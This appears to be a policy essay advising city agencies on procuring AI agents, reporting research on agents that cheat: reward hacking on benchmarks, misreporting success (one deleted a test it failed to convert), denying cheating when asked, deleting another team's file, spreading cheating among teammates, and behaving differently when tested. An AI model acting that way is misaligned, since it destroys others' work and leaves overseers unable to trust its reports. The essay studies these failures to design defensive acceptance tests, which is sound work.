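A model's ability to recognise a test is probably a smaller problem for the New York clause than for tests of conduct. A chatbot that doesn't know the minimum wage can't give the right figure even if it recognises the test, but a model that knows how to cheat may refrain when it thinks it is being tested. Real questions with their original spelling help in both cases because they look like ordinary use, though they wouldn't if the city sent all 775 from one account in a minute.

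Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how a model behaves. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios and found that the results were highly sensitive to the prompt. A buyer who accepts a supplier's score should ask for the exact prompt and test several other versions.

One way around the problem is to measure what a system does in use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. A city could review a random sample of its own agents' sessions in the same way. Because it could do so only after deployment, this review would supplement an acceptance test but couldn't replace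 it.

Such a review can also catch dishonesty, which the accuracy clause can't, by comparing an agent's report with its log. The New York chatbot contradicted the warning on its web page when it recommended itself for professional advice. It may not have had access to that warning, in which case the answer was wrong but not dishonest.

Asking the system whether it broke the rules is less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked.

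### Benchmarks that models can cheat

Cheating can also stop a benchmark from measuring the skill it is named for. An agent can sometimes pass a task's automatic checks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider these loopholes as models get better at solving problems.

Cheating can inflate a published score by a large amount. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 records of what they did. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. An agency that bought such a model for security work could get much less skill than the advertised score suggested.

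Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, an instruction made cheating more common. A contract that only requires the supplier to tell its system to behave would therefore protect the buyer only weakly.

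Cheating is hard to count because human inspectors and LLM graders can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A buyer could do the same in an acceptance test by putting an answer file where the agent has no permission to look and recording whether the agent opens it. This test would cover only the loopholes that the tester thought of, but the buyer and supplier would have little to dispute about the result.

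### Using a cheating score in a tender

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free up storage space, and an agent cheated by deleting a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over the 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the 20 models' scores ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. They included:

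| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results show that an outside tester can compare some kinds of conduct across models using one definition and one scoring rule. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy, which a buyer should read before relying on the scores.

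An agency buying an AI agent could reasonably use the scores to draw up a shortlist. It could also ask a bidder whose model cheated in half the runs to explain what it had done to prevent cheating in its product. The tender would have to name the exact model, because the scores of Google's two models in the table differ by almost 55 percentage points.

Small differences in score should count for much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so an agency shouldn't give a bidder extra points for a score of 4% over one of 6%. The average can also hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. An agency whose work resembles the scenario where the first model always cheats would find that model useless. Gray Swan publishes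 results for each environment, so the agency can check for this.

A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI models but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agency whose agent reads emails from the public might care more about resistance to these attacks than about cheating.

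The score also doesn't predict how often the delivered product will cheat, because the supplier may add its own system prompt, tools and permissions, and the agency's tasks may offer different opportunities to cheat. Agents also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% followed. An agency that plans to use a team of agents therefore has to test them together.

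For the contract itself, the agency needs a threshold on its own tasks. It could write 30 tasks based on its staff's work, plant a loophole in each, and run the delivered system ten times on each task. The contract could allow cheating in at most six of the 300 runs (2%), and in no more than two runs of any one task. The per-task limit matters because ten runs of one task provide less information than one run of each of ten different tasks, and because the system could otherwise cheat six times on the same task and still pass.
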